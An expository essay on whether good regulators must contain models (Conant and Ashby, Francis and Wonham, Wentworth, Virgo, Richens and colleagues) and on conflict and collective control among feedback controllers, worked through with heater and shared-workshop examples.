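An additional requirement on the sensor can determine part of its form. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* describes work by Elia and Mitter on the coarsest sensor that can stabilise a noiseless linear system. For one definition of coarseness, the best levels are spaced logarithmically, so the sensor makes fine distinctions near the goal and coarser ones further away. The labels given to those levels are still arbitrary.

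According to Krippendorff, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, the claim that every good regulator must be or contain a model of its system is a stronger version of the law of requisite variety. The regulator would need not only enough variety but also a representation whose structure corresponds to the system's, and counting readings or bits cannot establish that correspondence.

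## Whether the representation must be a model

A thermometer's reading rises and falls with the temperature of the room, but it gives no indication of what the temperature will be after an hour of heating. A model does, because it combines a representation with rules for predicting how that representation will change after an action. Principia Cybernetica's *Model*, a page that Joslyn and Turchin wrote in 1993, turns this into a condition. In Turchin's fuller version, which includes an action a, the condition is:

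M_a(R(w₁)) = R(w₂)

Here w₁ is the state of the world before the action and w₂ the state after it. R turns a state into a representation, as the sensor does, and M_a is the controller's rule for predicting the next representation. (The M used earlier for the sensor's own behaviour is a different function.) The representation predicted from R(w₁) has to match R(w₂). The functions f_a that Turchin used to define an object such as a teapot are rules of this kind.

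Suppose that every ten minutes the room moves a tenth of the way toward the temperature at which it would settle. On a night when it would settle at −10 degrees without heating, its next temperature is 0.9y + 0.1(a − 10). A heater with a model would contain the same rule, with p in place of y. At 15 degrees, with the coil supplying 30 degrees of warming, it would predict 15.5, and an accurate sensor would read 15.5 ten minutes later. If opening a window lowered the settling temperature by 10 degrees, the sensor would read 14.5 instead and the model would be wrong.

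On Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin argues that thought works because it implements models of the world, not because it statically reflects the world. He built time into the definition because he thinks talk of correspondence makes sense only if one can name a procedure that establishes it, and any procedure takes time. Principia Cybernetica's *Knowledge* adds the assumption that observing a state does not change it. A room sensor satisfies this closely enough, but a cold thermometer violates it by cooling a thimble of hot water.

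### A thermostat that predicts nothing

A cruder heater takes a reading every ten minutes. If the air is below 20 degrees, its contact closes and the coil supplies 40 degrees of warming until the next reading. Otherwise the coil stays off. On the same night, a room that starts between 17 and 21 degrees stays in that range. The highest it can reach is just under 21, after heating from just below 20, and the lowest is 17, after cooling from exactly 20.

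This heater has no rule for predicting anything, and an engineer could not add one that worked from the current reading alone. A room at 15 degrees and a room at 19.9 both give the reading "below 20", but after ten minutes of heating they are at 16.5 and 20.9. The same reading and the same action lead to different next readings, so no function M_a can satisfy Turchin's condition. The heater still regulates the temperature because it only needs to push it in the right direction.

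Joslyn makes the same division in his diagrams. A simple control system has a decision rule, which turns a representation into an action, while a model has a prediction rule, which turns one representation into another. More complex control systems can contain both. He calls a model inside such a system an endo-model, and an observer's model of the system an exo-model.

### The good regulator theorem

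Conant and Ashby wanted to show that this kind of simplicity makes a regulator less effective, and that the best regulators must model the system they regulate. They hoped that engineers, and anyone trying to explain what a brain does, would then have to treat model-making as necessary rather than optional.

Their theorem concerns a system whose state varies randomly, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird, the wind and the gun belong to the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system with the same action.

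The proof is easiest to follow with two kinds of night, cold and mild, that occur equally often. High heat on a cold night and low heat on a mild night both bring the room to 20 degrees, while low heat on a cold night leaves it at 16. Suppose a heater always runs on low on mild nights and on high on cold nights, except for one cold night in ten, when it runs on low. The room then reaches 20 degrees on 95 per cent of nights and 16 on the other 5 per cent, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.29 bits. If the heater runs on high on every cold night, the entropy falls to zero.

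The general argument is the same. Suppose a regulator responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a given state only if the outcome stays the same. For example, it might toss a coin on cold nights to choose between two identical coils. Conant and Ashby count such coin tosses as unnecessary complexity. Without them, each state has exactly one response, which completes the proof.

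### Why critics object to the word "model"

The abstract's claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system is stronger than the theorem. An isomorphism can be reversed, but the theorem only establishes a function from the system to the regulator. The heater that sorted 12 kinds of night into three settings did as well as any heater with three settings could, and its setting was a function of the night. But each setting covered four kinds of night, so nobody could tell from the setting which of the four it was.

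The function can even be constant. Suppose an unheated cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather. A heater that is always off is then an optimal regulator of the cellar. It responds to all weather in the same way, yet by the theorem's definition it is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

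Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and everything else. Their examples ran from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, to a subway map that shows only the connections. They also admitted that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim of this kind true. The definition they chose requires only that the regulator's actions be the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

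Another problem, which John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), is that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the state of the system. A regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model even though it inferred nothing. The repair is simple if the regulator's inputs determine the state, because every optimal regulator without needless randomness then behaves as if it first reconstructed the state and then acted on it. But a printed table of inputs and actions would behave the same way without reconstructing anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to partly random outcomes, though it does not use "model" in a stronger sense.

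A 2022 blog post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the theorem correct but trivial. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) still use the strong reading in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, where they describe good regulation as a one-to-one relationship between regulator and system. But their own example has a regulator with three states and a system with six, so the relationship can't be one-to-one.

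Turchin's condition relates the present to what comes next, but the theorem relates only the present response to the present state. The points above wouldn't matter much if the theorem also involved prediction.

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham (1976), a result from control engineering, does involve change over time. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe it as control theory's version of Conant and Ashby's idea. In its basic form, the principle concerns linear systems whose controller responds to the error. To remove the error completely, and to keep doing so when the system itself changes slightly, the controller must contain a process that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance.

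Integral action, which removes the error that a proportional heater leaves, is the standard example. Once the room is at 20 degrees, the heater's output stays constant, so its rule is a′ = a. A constant disturbance follows the same rule, d′ = d.

Other disturbances need other processes. If the night gets colder by a degree at every step, an integrator has to store a rate of increase as well as a level of heat, so that the heat keeps rising while the error is zero. To cancel a regular cycle of warm days and cold nights, the heater needs a 24-hour oscillation that continues even when the error is zero.

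After the room has settled, the integrator's heat equals g − d, so anyone who knows the goal can work out from it how cold the night is, even though the heater has no outdoor sensor. This comes much closer to Turchin's condition than the good regulator theorem does, because the controller's state represents the disturbance and changes by the same rule. But it models only how the weather changes, not the walls or the air in the room, and it is accurate only after the heater has stopped making corrections.

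The conclusion also depends on requiring the error to stay at zero when the system changes. A feedforward heater can cancel a constant disturbance without an integrator, but only until its coil ages. If the household accepts 17 degrees instead of 20, a proportional heater is enough and the principle does not apply.

### Keeping a forecast overnight

Wentworth's main revision concerns when a regulator must store something that can properly be called a model. In his version, the regulator receives information in two rounds. After the first round, it decides what to keep, and storing more carries a penalty. The second round determines which of several tasks it faces, and then it acts.

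Suppose an evening weather reading takes one of four values. Two mean a 10 per cent chance of frost, one means 50 per cent and one means 90. In the morning, before anyone knows whether frost will come, the controller may have to decide whether to drain a pipe. Draining costs 3 and a burst pipe costs 10, so it should drain if the chance of frost is above 30 per cent. If this is the only task it faces, it needs to remember only whether the chance was above 30 per cent, and it can forget the difference between 50 and 90.

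Now add a second possible task, covering some plants worth 10 at a cost of 7. The plants are worth covering only if the chance of frost is above 70 per cent, so the controller must distinguish 50 per cent from 90 per cent in case this is the task. It still need not distinguish the two readings that mean 10 per cent, because storing the difference would use memory and no task depends on it. Its memory therefore has exactly three states, one for each probability of frost.

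Wentworth proves this in general. If for every two different probability distributions over the system's state there is some task on which the best decisions differ, then the smallest memory that allows optimal decisions corresponds one-to-one with the distribution given the evidence, however the memory encodes it. This is a claim about what is inside the regulator, which neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor Wentworth's first repair could support.

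The result depends heavily on its conditions. If using more storage carried no penalty, the controller could keep the raw reading and be just as successful. If it only had to be nearly optimal, it could merge 50 and 90 and perform slightly worse. The result concerns the information the controller has about a state, in this case frost, and doesn't require a rule for predicting the effects of its actions.

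### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues instead drop the requirement that a model be a part of the regulator, which lets them prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator in their setting, including the crude thermostat.

They describe regulator and environment as two deterministic machines that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses a good set, the combined states of the two machines that count as success. The regulator is good if the good set contains a non-empty set of combined states that the two machines never leave once they are in it. For the crude thermostat, suppose the household accepts anything from 15 to 25 degrees. One such set consists of "coil on, room from 17 up to 20" together with "coil off, room from 20 to 21".

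The observer can now use this set to attribute beliefs to the heater. When the coil is on, the observer says that the heater believes the room is between 17 and 20 degrees, and when the coil is off, between 20 and 21. The theorem requires these beliefs to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is between 17 and 20, heats it for ten minutes and then reads "below 20" can infer that it's now between 18.3 and 20. The heater's coil is still on, so the observer still attributes the belief "17 to 20", which is less precise but true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. If the reading is "not below 20", the person infers a temperature between 20 and 21, which is also the heater's new attributed belief.

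A system is a good regulator if and only if it can be interpreted in this way. The proof is short because the two descriptions are nearly the same. The condition that the machines never leave the set is also the condition that the beliefs update consistently, written in different notation.

A different observer could attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat, because "coil on, room from 15 up to 20" and "coil off, room from 20 to 25" also form a set that the machines never leave. The attributed model also doesn't have to describe the actual environment. In Joslyn's terms such models are exo-models, although Virgo and colleagues insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

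They also acknowledge that a theorem this general covers trivial cases. A doorstop has only one state and still satisfies the theorem. An observer can say that it always believes the door to be in one of the acceptable positions. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects satisfies the theorem too, with beliefs that change as evidence comes in. The doorstop's model is trivial and the detective's is not, but the authors leave a measure of the difference to later work. They reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that the designer of a regulator must begin by building a model.

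The theorem shows that a successful regulator can always be described as having beliefs, but it leaves open whether that description explains anything. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing to a description of its contact and coil.

### Questioning an agent about its world

Regulation means success at one task, but the most ambitious recent results concern agents that succeed at many. These results come from machine learning, where the usual term is "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and covers anything from predictors of a system's dynamics to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it in a sense close to Turchin's. Their world model is an approximation, with limited error, of the probability that an action in one state will lead to another state.

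In 2024, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe the current state, every state can be reached from every other, and the transition probabilities don't change. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a set of alternative sequences, and for every goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

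The proof uses an agent's choices between bets to estimate probabilities. Suppose a switch works with a probability of 0.7, and an experimenter wants to find this number by watching the agent. She gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can begin with action A and must then find that the switch works at most k times in ten tries, or it can begin with action B and must then find that the switch works more than k times. Its first action shows which branch it has chosen. When k is 6, the first branch succeeds 35 per cent of the time, so a perfect agent chooses B. When k is 7, the first branch succeeds 62 per cent of the time, so the agent chooses A. Because the choice changes when k reaches 7 out of ten tries, the experimenter estimates the probability as 0.7.

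Longer goals give better estimates. If P is the true probability, the error is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the switch, a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps reveals the probability to within 0.065. An agent whose success rate may be as low as half the best possible reveals it to within 0.092. The probability of a rare event is harder to recover. If the true probability is 0.01, the error for the same perfect agent can be as large as 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could have ignored the event altogether.

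Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal even if its choices place no useful bound on the transition probabilities. World models become necessary only for goals that take several steps.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle longer goals. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal length, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet the assumption. These results are encouraging, but the environment was small and artificial.

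*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that may act at random and see their environment imperfectly. The shortfall δ must then be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two branches by coin toss would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound also rises, from 0.051 to 0.081 for the sticky switch with goals of 201 steps and δ at 0.2.

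For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also found simpler bets. The agent chooses between betting that the switch will work r times in a row and betting that it will fail on a single try. If the switch works with probability 0.7, the chance of a failure is 30 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for three successes in a row and 24 per cent for four. An agent that prefers three successes to a failure, and a failure to four successes, has placed the probability between about 0.68 and 0.72.

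Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to agents with only partial observation is strange. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent wouldn't need to know the hidden world. The optimal agent in the proof can wander at random after its first move because it has unlimited time, and a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

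The goals in the original theorem's proof are bets on how often an event will happen, so it isn't very surprising that an agent has to know the frequencies to choose well. It is less obvious that ordinary-looking abilities, such as reaching a state and repeating an action there, can be combined into such bets. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small family of about n goals. However, an agent could fail at these goals and still be highly competent at other things.

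The theorem also derives the model from the agent's choices taken together. The experimenter combines the answers into a table of probabilities, but the agent may contain no such table. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. In Turchin's terms, someone who questions the agent long enough can write down M_a, but the agent may never compute it.

### Regulating without a picture of the world

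The enactive approach in cognitive science holds that meaning arises from an organism's need to keep itself going, and its supporters are wary of explaining behaviour by internal descriptions of the world. They can point to examples such as a small cart described by Valentino Braitenberg, which has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the cart turns left and drives toward the lamp. If somebody moves the lamp, the cart turns to follow it, even though the cart has no memory and predicts nothing.

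Richens and colleagues cite the best-known argument for designing machines without a model, Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. A stored picture takes effort to maintain and goes out of date, whereas looking again takes little effort and always gives current information. The crude thermostat, for example, doesn't need to remember how warm the room was an hour ago.

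The argument works well when everything that matters can be sensed. It works badly for frost that hasn't come yet, which is why Wentworth's controller had to retain some information through the night. The agent in the 2025 theorem is an even clearer case. It can see the complete state of its world at every step, so it doesn't need to store that state, but it can't see how likely an action is to work. Observation therefore replaces R, the representation of the present state, but not M_a.

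An enactivist could answer that the missing knowledge is a skill. The cart's wiring suits it to a world with lamps, but nobody would say that the wires describe lamps. The 2025 theorem is compatible with this answer, since it shows only that a versatile agent's choices carry information about the probabilities. The two sides then disagree mostly about whether such information counts as a model when no part of the agent holds it separately.

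Virgo and colleagues suggest that the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Their good set can consist of states of the regulator itself, such as a safe range of body temperature, so the theorem covers an organism that regulates only its own body. Such an organism can still be interpreted as having beliefs about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues compare these beliefs to the enactive notion of meaning, since both arise from the dynamics of staying alive. But an enactivist concedes little by accepting such beliefs, because a doorstop can also be interpreted as having them.

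### What each theorem assumes and proves

| Result | Main assumptions | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby) | The regulator responds directly to the system's state, minimises the entropy of the outcome and has no needless randomness | Its action is a function of the state, possibly a constant one |
| Internal model principle (Francis and Wonham) | A linear system with feedback of the error, and no lasting error even if the system changes slightly | The controller can generate the disturbance's pattern |
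| Revised theorem (Wentworth) | Optimal decisions, costly storage and a wide enough range of later tasks | The memory corresponds to the probabilities of the system's states |
| Theorem for embodied agents (Virgo and colleagues) | Deterministic machines that stay within a good set | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs, possibly trivial ones |
| World-model theorem (Richens and colleagues) | A finite, visible and unchanging environment, and success at many goals of several steps | The agent's choices reveal the probabilities of what its actions will do |
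| Extension to hidden states and random choices (Cifuentes) | Goals about hidden states, a shortfall below one half and no cost for delay | The same, with a larger error |

Turchin's condition requires a way to predict the effects of the agent's own actions. Only the last two results provide one, and they provide it to whoever is questioning the agent.

Most of the results in the table add nothing about the crude thermostat. The good regulator theorem adds nothing because the thermostat's action is, by construction, a function of the room's temperature. The thermostat also fails the conditions of other theorems, because it never removes the error completely, stores nothing for a later task, and pursues a single goal. Only the theorem for embodied agents adds something, which is a way of describing the thermostat.

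## Conflict and cooperation over shared variables

A controller often shares its surroundings with other controllers. Turchin and Heylighen classify the interactions of control systems by their goals. They call an interaction conflict if the goals are distinct, cooperation if they are the same, and communication if there are no fixed goals. Two people choosing a name for a tool fit this last description if neither minds which name they choose. But people also communicate when they have fixed goals, as when someone asks for the salt.

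A conflict between controllers requires both distinct goals and coupling, meaning that what one controller does changes the variable that the other controls. A woman who wants her bath at 40 degrees has no conflict with a man in another town who wants his cellar at 12, because neither affects the other's temperature.

### Two tenants and one room

The simplest coupling is a single shared variable. Suppose a tailor and a wine merchant rent a workshop together. She wants it at 20 degrees and he wants it at 10. Each has a machine that can heat or cool, with an accurate sensor and a gain of 100. If a₁ is the warming from her machine, a₂ the warming from his, and d the temperature without either, then:

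- y = a₁ + a₂ + d
- a₁ = 100(20 − y)
- a₂ = 100(10 − y)

On a night when d is 0, the room settles at 3,000/201, or about 14.9 degrees. Her machine heats by 507 degrees and his cools by 493. Alone, her machine would hold the room at 19.8 degrees with only about 20 degrees of heating. With his machine also running, hers supplies more than 25 times as much heat, and the room is about five degrees colder.

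The effort comes from the difference between the two goals. Subtracting one rule from the other shows that the two actions differ by the gain times that difference, whatever the weather.

| Gain of each machine | Room | Tailor's action | Merchant's action | Change in room per degree of weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14.3 | 57 | −43 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 507 | −493 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 5,007 | −4,993 | 0.0005 |

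This is why Powers holds that better control makes the consequences of conflict worse. When one system increases its effort, most of the increase only cancels an increase by the other.

No real machine could cool a room by 493 degrees, so suppose each can heat or cool it by at most 300. The merchant's machine then cools at full power whenever the room is above 13 degrees, and the tailor's heats at full power whenever it is below 17. Between those temperatures the two cancel exactly, which leaves y = d. If the weather alone would bring the room to 14 degrees, it stays at 14 even though both machines are running at full power. On a colder night the merchant's machine has some capacity left and keeps the room just under 13, while on a warmer night the tailor's has some left and keeps it just over 17.

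Neither machine can detect that it has an opponent. Martin Taylor, who has extended Powers's theory to groups, writes in *Powers of Perceptual Control* that in conflicts generally, each controller perceives only a variable that hardly moves however hard the controller acts on it. The tailor's sensor would give the same reading if she were alone and the weather were extremely cold.

### A wall between them

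Now suppose the tenants put up a partition. It is 10 degrees outside, and they measure temperature from there, so the tailor's goal is 10 and the merchant's is 0. A share c of each machine's warming gets through the wall:

- y₁ = a₁ + c·a₂
- y₂ = c·a₁ + a₂

Adding and subtracting these equations gives the actions that meet both goals:

- a₁ + a₂ = (g₁ + g₂)/(1 + c)
- a₁ − a₂ = (g₁ − g₂)/(1 − c)

| Share through the wall, c | Actions for goals 10 and 0 | Actions for goals 10 and 10 |
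| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 each |
| 0.5 | 13.3 and −6.7 | 6.7 each |
| 0.9 | 52.6 and −47.4 | 5.3 each |
| 0.99 | 502.5 and −497.5 | 5.0 each |
| 1 | None | Any two that add up to 10 |

With a perfectly insulating wall, the merchant can leave his machine off. As the wall gets thinner, the effort needed to keep the rooms at different temperatures grows without limit, while the effort needed to warm both together falls by half. The coupling therefore makes some pairs of goals easier to meet and others harder. If the machines are limited to 300 degrees, goals of 10 and 0 can be met for values of c up to about 0.98.

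The coupling can also be negative. If each machine warms its own room by drawing heat out of the other, c might be −0.9. Goals of 10 and −10 then require actions of 5.3 and −5.3, because each tenant's heating or cooling helps the other. But two tailors who both want 10 degrees need actions of 100 each. Here distinct goals are compatible and identical ones conflict, the opposite of what Turchin and Heylighen's classification implies.

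Powers gives an everyday example of this. If too many people take up macramé, the local shop runs short of supplies. The same words describe everyone's goal, but each person wants the string in her own hands. Having "the same goal" leads to cooperation when people want the same value for one shared variable, but it can lead to a shortage when they want equal values for separate variables that draw on one supply.

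People with different goals can help each other without knowing it. Taylor (1997), in *Structures of Autonomous Perceptual Control Systems*, imagines a cook and a helmsman on a small ship in choppy water. The cook throws his used frying oil overboard, which calms the waves a little and makes it easier to hold a straight course. The steadier ship lets the cook fry with more oil, so he has more to throw overboard next time. (Taylor admits that the example is somewhat strained.)

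Taylor argues that in a large enough population, some controllers are almost certain to help others. If the chance that one controller helps another is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one such link is roughly even among 250 controllers and 90 per cent among 480, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of controllers. Taylor grants that harmful links are much more common, but he expects them to disappear because controllers doing badly keep changing at random, while those doing well stay as they are. Most of the argument depends on this assumption, but a controller can also do well while harming another. A shopkeeper who is driving a rival out of business, for example, has no reason to change.

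### When the effort keeps growing

Integral action makes the conflict in the shared workshop worse. Suppose each machine changes its output at every step by a tenth of its error. The room settles at 15 degrees, but both errors remain. At each step, the tailor's machine adds another half-degree of warming and the merchant's adds another half-degree of cooling. After 1,000 steps their outputs differ by 1,000 degrees, as much as those of the proportional machines with a gain of 100, and the difference is still growing.

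According to Taylor, this continues until one controller reaches its maximum output, after which the other controls the variable as though the weaker one were not there. The other controller does bring the variable to the value it wants, but it must keep counteracting the weaker one's output. Suppose both machines have a maximum output of 300 degrees and d is 0. The tailor's machine reaches its limit first because it also has to warm the cold room. The merchant's machine then brings the room to 10 degrees, but it has to keep cooling by 290 degrees to hold it there.

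The weather determines which machine, if either, reaches its goal. When d is 30, the merchant's machine reaches its output limit first and the room settles at 20 degrees. When d is between 10 and 20, both machines reach their limits and the room temperature varies with the weather. Integral action has widened the unregulated range from 13–17 degrees to the whole interval between the two goals.

A wall stops the escalation, but perhaps so slowly that for a long time a conflict with a solution looks just like one without. With c at 0.9, the actions level off at 52.6 and −47.4. If each machine corrects by half its error at every step, the difference between the two rooms takes about 14 steps to get halfway to its final value, or about 138 steps with c at 0.99.

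Escalation can occur even when goals don't conflict. Suppose two people share an electric blanket with separate dials, and each dial is wired to the other person's side. Both could have the warmth they want. But when one of them is slightly cold and turns up her dial, she warms her partner, who turns his down and makes her colder still. In the shared workshop, the gap grows by the same amount at every step because the two machines' actions offset each other. With the crossed dials, each correction widens the gap and so prompts a larger correction, which is positive feedback.

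Positive feedback is central to the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of how violent conflict escalates, but he did not specify it mathematically. In *Cycles of Conflict*, McClelland (2014) used perceptual control theory to build an alternative model that simulates each party as a control system. He claims that the model accounts for many features of Collins's theory and reveals dynamics the theory omits.

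### Control without a controller

Kent McClelland, also a sociologist, had introduced collective control in 1993 with a demonstration for the Control Systems Group, an association of researchers who used Powers's theory. In Taylor's description, two controllers with integral action and different goals acted on one variable, and neither could bring it to its own goal. Yet anyone who pushed the variable would have met resistance, as if a single controller were holding it at a value between the two goals. The apparent gain was the sum of the two gains, and the apparent goal was the average of the two goals, weighted by gain. The effect lasted only while the conflict was escalating.

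For proportional controllers this follows from the algebra:

y = (G₁g₁ + G₂g₂ + d)/(1 + G₁ + G₂)

The workshop behaves exactly as it would with one machine that had a gain of 200 and a goal of 15. Neither tenant gets the temperature they want, but it is steadier than either could make it alone, since a one-degree change in the weather moves it by 1/201 of a degree instead of 1/101. Opposed muscles similarly hold a joint at a particular angle when they balance each other. Kent McClelland's faculty page lists a 2004 paper on collective control with the subtitle "Constructing Order from Conflict".

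Taylor extends the idea to crowds with a thought experiment. Players stand around a large slippery table and slide pebbles at a puck, which they can usually hit but can't steer. They need a moment to fetch each new pebble. A player slides a pebble only when a hit would push the puck towards her target, and does so less often when the puck is nearly there. With enough players who share a target, the puck glides to it as if an invisible hand were moving it. If the players form two teams with different targets, the puck jitters around the average of all the players' targets.

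The puck settles at the average of the players' preferred positions if each player's rate of throwing rises in proportion to the puck's distance from where that player wants it. If everybody threw at the same steady rate until the puck arrived, seven players who wanted it at 10 on a line would beat three who wanted it at 20, and the puck would stop at 10 instead of 13. Collective control can therefore produce a compromise or a victory for the majority, depending on how each player's effort varies with that player's error.

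Taylor then adds an observer, Dee, who can move the puck but is invisible to the players. When she pushes it away, it comes back. When she hides the pebbles, or covers the table with fog so that the players can't see the puck, it stays where she puts it. This is essentially Powers's test for a controlled quantity, and the puck passes. Dee concludes that somebody called Con, who doesn't actually exist, is watching the puck through the players' eyes and telling them when to throw.

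The test can therefore show that a variable is under control without showing that any single thing controls it. Turchin's scheme also requires a representation, and Con has none. Powers likewise denies that an army is a control system in the sense that a soldier is one, because only the people in an army sense and compare things. Taylor is less sure that individuals differ so much from groups. A perceptual signal in the brain is a total over many neurons, no two of which are likely to have the same connections, so he thinks a person's perceptions may be as "virtual" as Con's.

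Taylor distinguishes collective control from what he calls a collective side effect. Almost everything people do uses energy, and together they warm the planet, but the warming is a side effect because presumably nobody is trying to cause it. The difference would show if somebody reduced the warming, because nobody would act to restore it.

### Too many goals for the available actions

In 1979, Powers explained conflict by counting degrees of freedom, the number of values needed to describe the state of something completely. An object in space has six, three for position and three for orientation. The tenants' two machines have two, one output each. With c at 0.9, only one pair of outputs meets the goals of 10 and 0, so those goals use up both degrees of freedom. If the landlady also wants the corridor 8 degrees warmer than outdoors, and the corridor gets nine-tenths of the warming from each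 machine, the three people's goals can't all be met. The outputs that satisfy the tenants together supply 5.3 degrees of warming, so the corridor gets only 4.7.

Powers applies this first to a single person, in whom several higher control systems may set goals for the same lower ones at once. That works if each higher system controls an independent aspect of what the person perceives. Some overlap does little harm because feedback corrects for it, just as the tenants could tolerate a c of 0.5. But Powers thinks the brain organises itself by trial and error, which is unlikely to find the one arrangement that uses every degree of freedom. He concludes that there must be many more degrees of freedom than a person uses at any one time.

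Powers says that once all but one of n independent goals are fixed, only one value for the last goal avoids conflict. This is puzzling, because by his own definition one degree of freedom remains, so the last goal should be free to take any value. The claim makes sense only if higher-level goals have already used up that degree of freedom. For example, if the tenants insist on their two temperatures, choosing the output of one machine fixes the output of the other.

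Powers then extends the argument to society, where he thinks free competition fails to reduce conflict as it should in principle. People who lose in one field could move to another until everyone has a niche. But he argues that people have come to admire conflict for its own sake, and that they share a manufactured world of familiar jobs, goods and pastimes that offers fewer choices than the physical one. As a population grows and becomes more standardised, he expects conflict to rise steeply, long before the last degree of freedom is gone.

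Powers says that this relationship "assumes the proportions of a natural law", which is far too strong. He offers no measurements and no way to count a society's degrees of freedom. Newcomers also add means of acting, not only goals. If ten tenants' rooms all shared warmth equally, the extra effort each tenant needed to differ from the average would still be that difference divided by 1 − c, the same as for two. In this model, crowding increases the effort spent on conflict only if it also makes the walls thinner, which raises c. Standardisation can even prevent conflict, as it does when everybody drives on the same side of the road.

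In a 1997 talk, Taylor represents each perception as a direction in a space with one dimension for every feature of the world that matters. If two controllers each act along the direction they perceive, c is the cosine of the angle between those directions, so a c of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a given pair of controllers rarely conflicts. With enough controllers, however, some pairs will almost certainly act in nearly the same direction.

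The geometry also shows how much effort the tenants waste. Actions of 52.6 and −47.4, at an angle of 26 degrees, have the same net effect as a single push of 22.9 at right angles to the merchant's perception. That push wouldn't disturb him, so he could switch off his machine. But neither controller has a signal that shows how much it disturbs the other, and Taylor concludes that controllers which adjust only to improve their own control will never find this arrangement.

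Moving agents often have room to avoid each other. In a crowd simulation described by the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory (IAPCT), every agent has two control systems, one to stay close to a target and one to keep a certain distance from other agents. Changing the number of agents and their settings produces anything from ducklings following a parent to large crowds. Two agents can usually meet both goals on an open surface by walking round each other, but they could not do this in a passage one person wide, where neither can step aside.

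### Ways out

The most obvious way to end a conflict is to change the goals. If the tailor and the merchant both settle for 15 degrees in their shared workshop, each machine heats by 7.5 degrees and the room stays at 14.9, the same temperature as during the conflict. A partial compromise helps less than one might expect, because with a gain of 100, goals of 15.5 and 14.5 still produce actions of 57.5 and −42.5. Tolerating a range of temperatures works better. If the merchant accepted anything up to 16 degrees and the tailor anything from 14, neither machine would have to oppose the other between those temperatures.

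The merchant and the tailor can both get what they want if they control separate variables. To find out what someone wants, Powers asks why they control a particular variable. Somebody adjusting a tap wants warm water because she is filling a bath, and she is filling a bath because she wants to be clean. Asking why identifies a goal higher in the hierarchy, and asking how to reach that goal may then lead to a different lower-level one. The merchant wants the room cool so that his wine will keep, and a wine cabinet would do that. The tailor wants warm hands, and a small heater beside her bench might be enough. Powers thinks conflict is easiest to avoid when there are many ways to reach each goal.

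Lower gain also reduces the effort. With both gains at 10, the actions fall to 57 and −43, but the room responds ten times as much to the weather. If only the merchant lowers his gain to 10, the room goes to 18.9 degrees, close to what the tailor wanted. If he raises it to 1,000, the room goes to 10.9. Each tenant can therefore bring the room closer to the temperature they want by raising their own gain, but if both do, the room ends up near 15 degrees and the effort is ten times as great.

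### Rules and preferences

Game theory studies situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Each party has preferences among outcomes and a set of strategies, whereas a controller has a goal and a fixed feedback rule. Researchers on war treat game theory and feedback models as different approaches. Hendrickson and McNamara used system dynamics, which simulates feedback over time, to study what leads countries into conflict. They contrasted it with the econometrics and game theory that dominate political science.

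For the shared workshop, the two approaches give the same answer. Suppose each tenant wants to minimise a cost made up of the squared error in temperature plus a hundredth of the squared action:

cost = (y − g)² + 0.01a²

Given what the other machine is doing, the best action is a = 100(g − y), which is the proportional rule with a gain of 100. The game's equilibrium, where neither tenant can do better by changing only their own action, is therefore the same 14.9 degrees as before, with actions of 507 and −493. A tenant who cared only about temperature would correspond to integral action. For two such tenants, with outputs limited to 300 and d at 0, the equilibrium is 300 and −290, the same outputs the integral machines reach.

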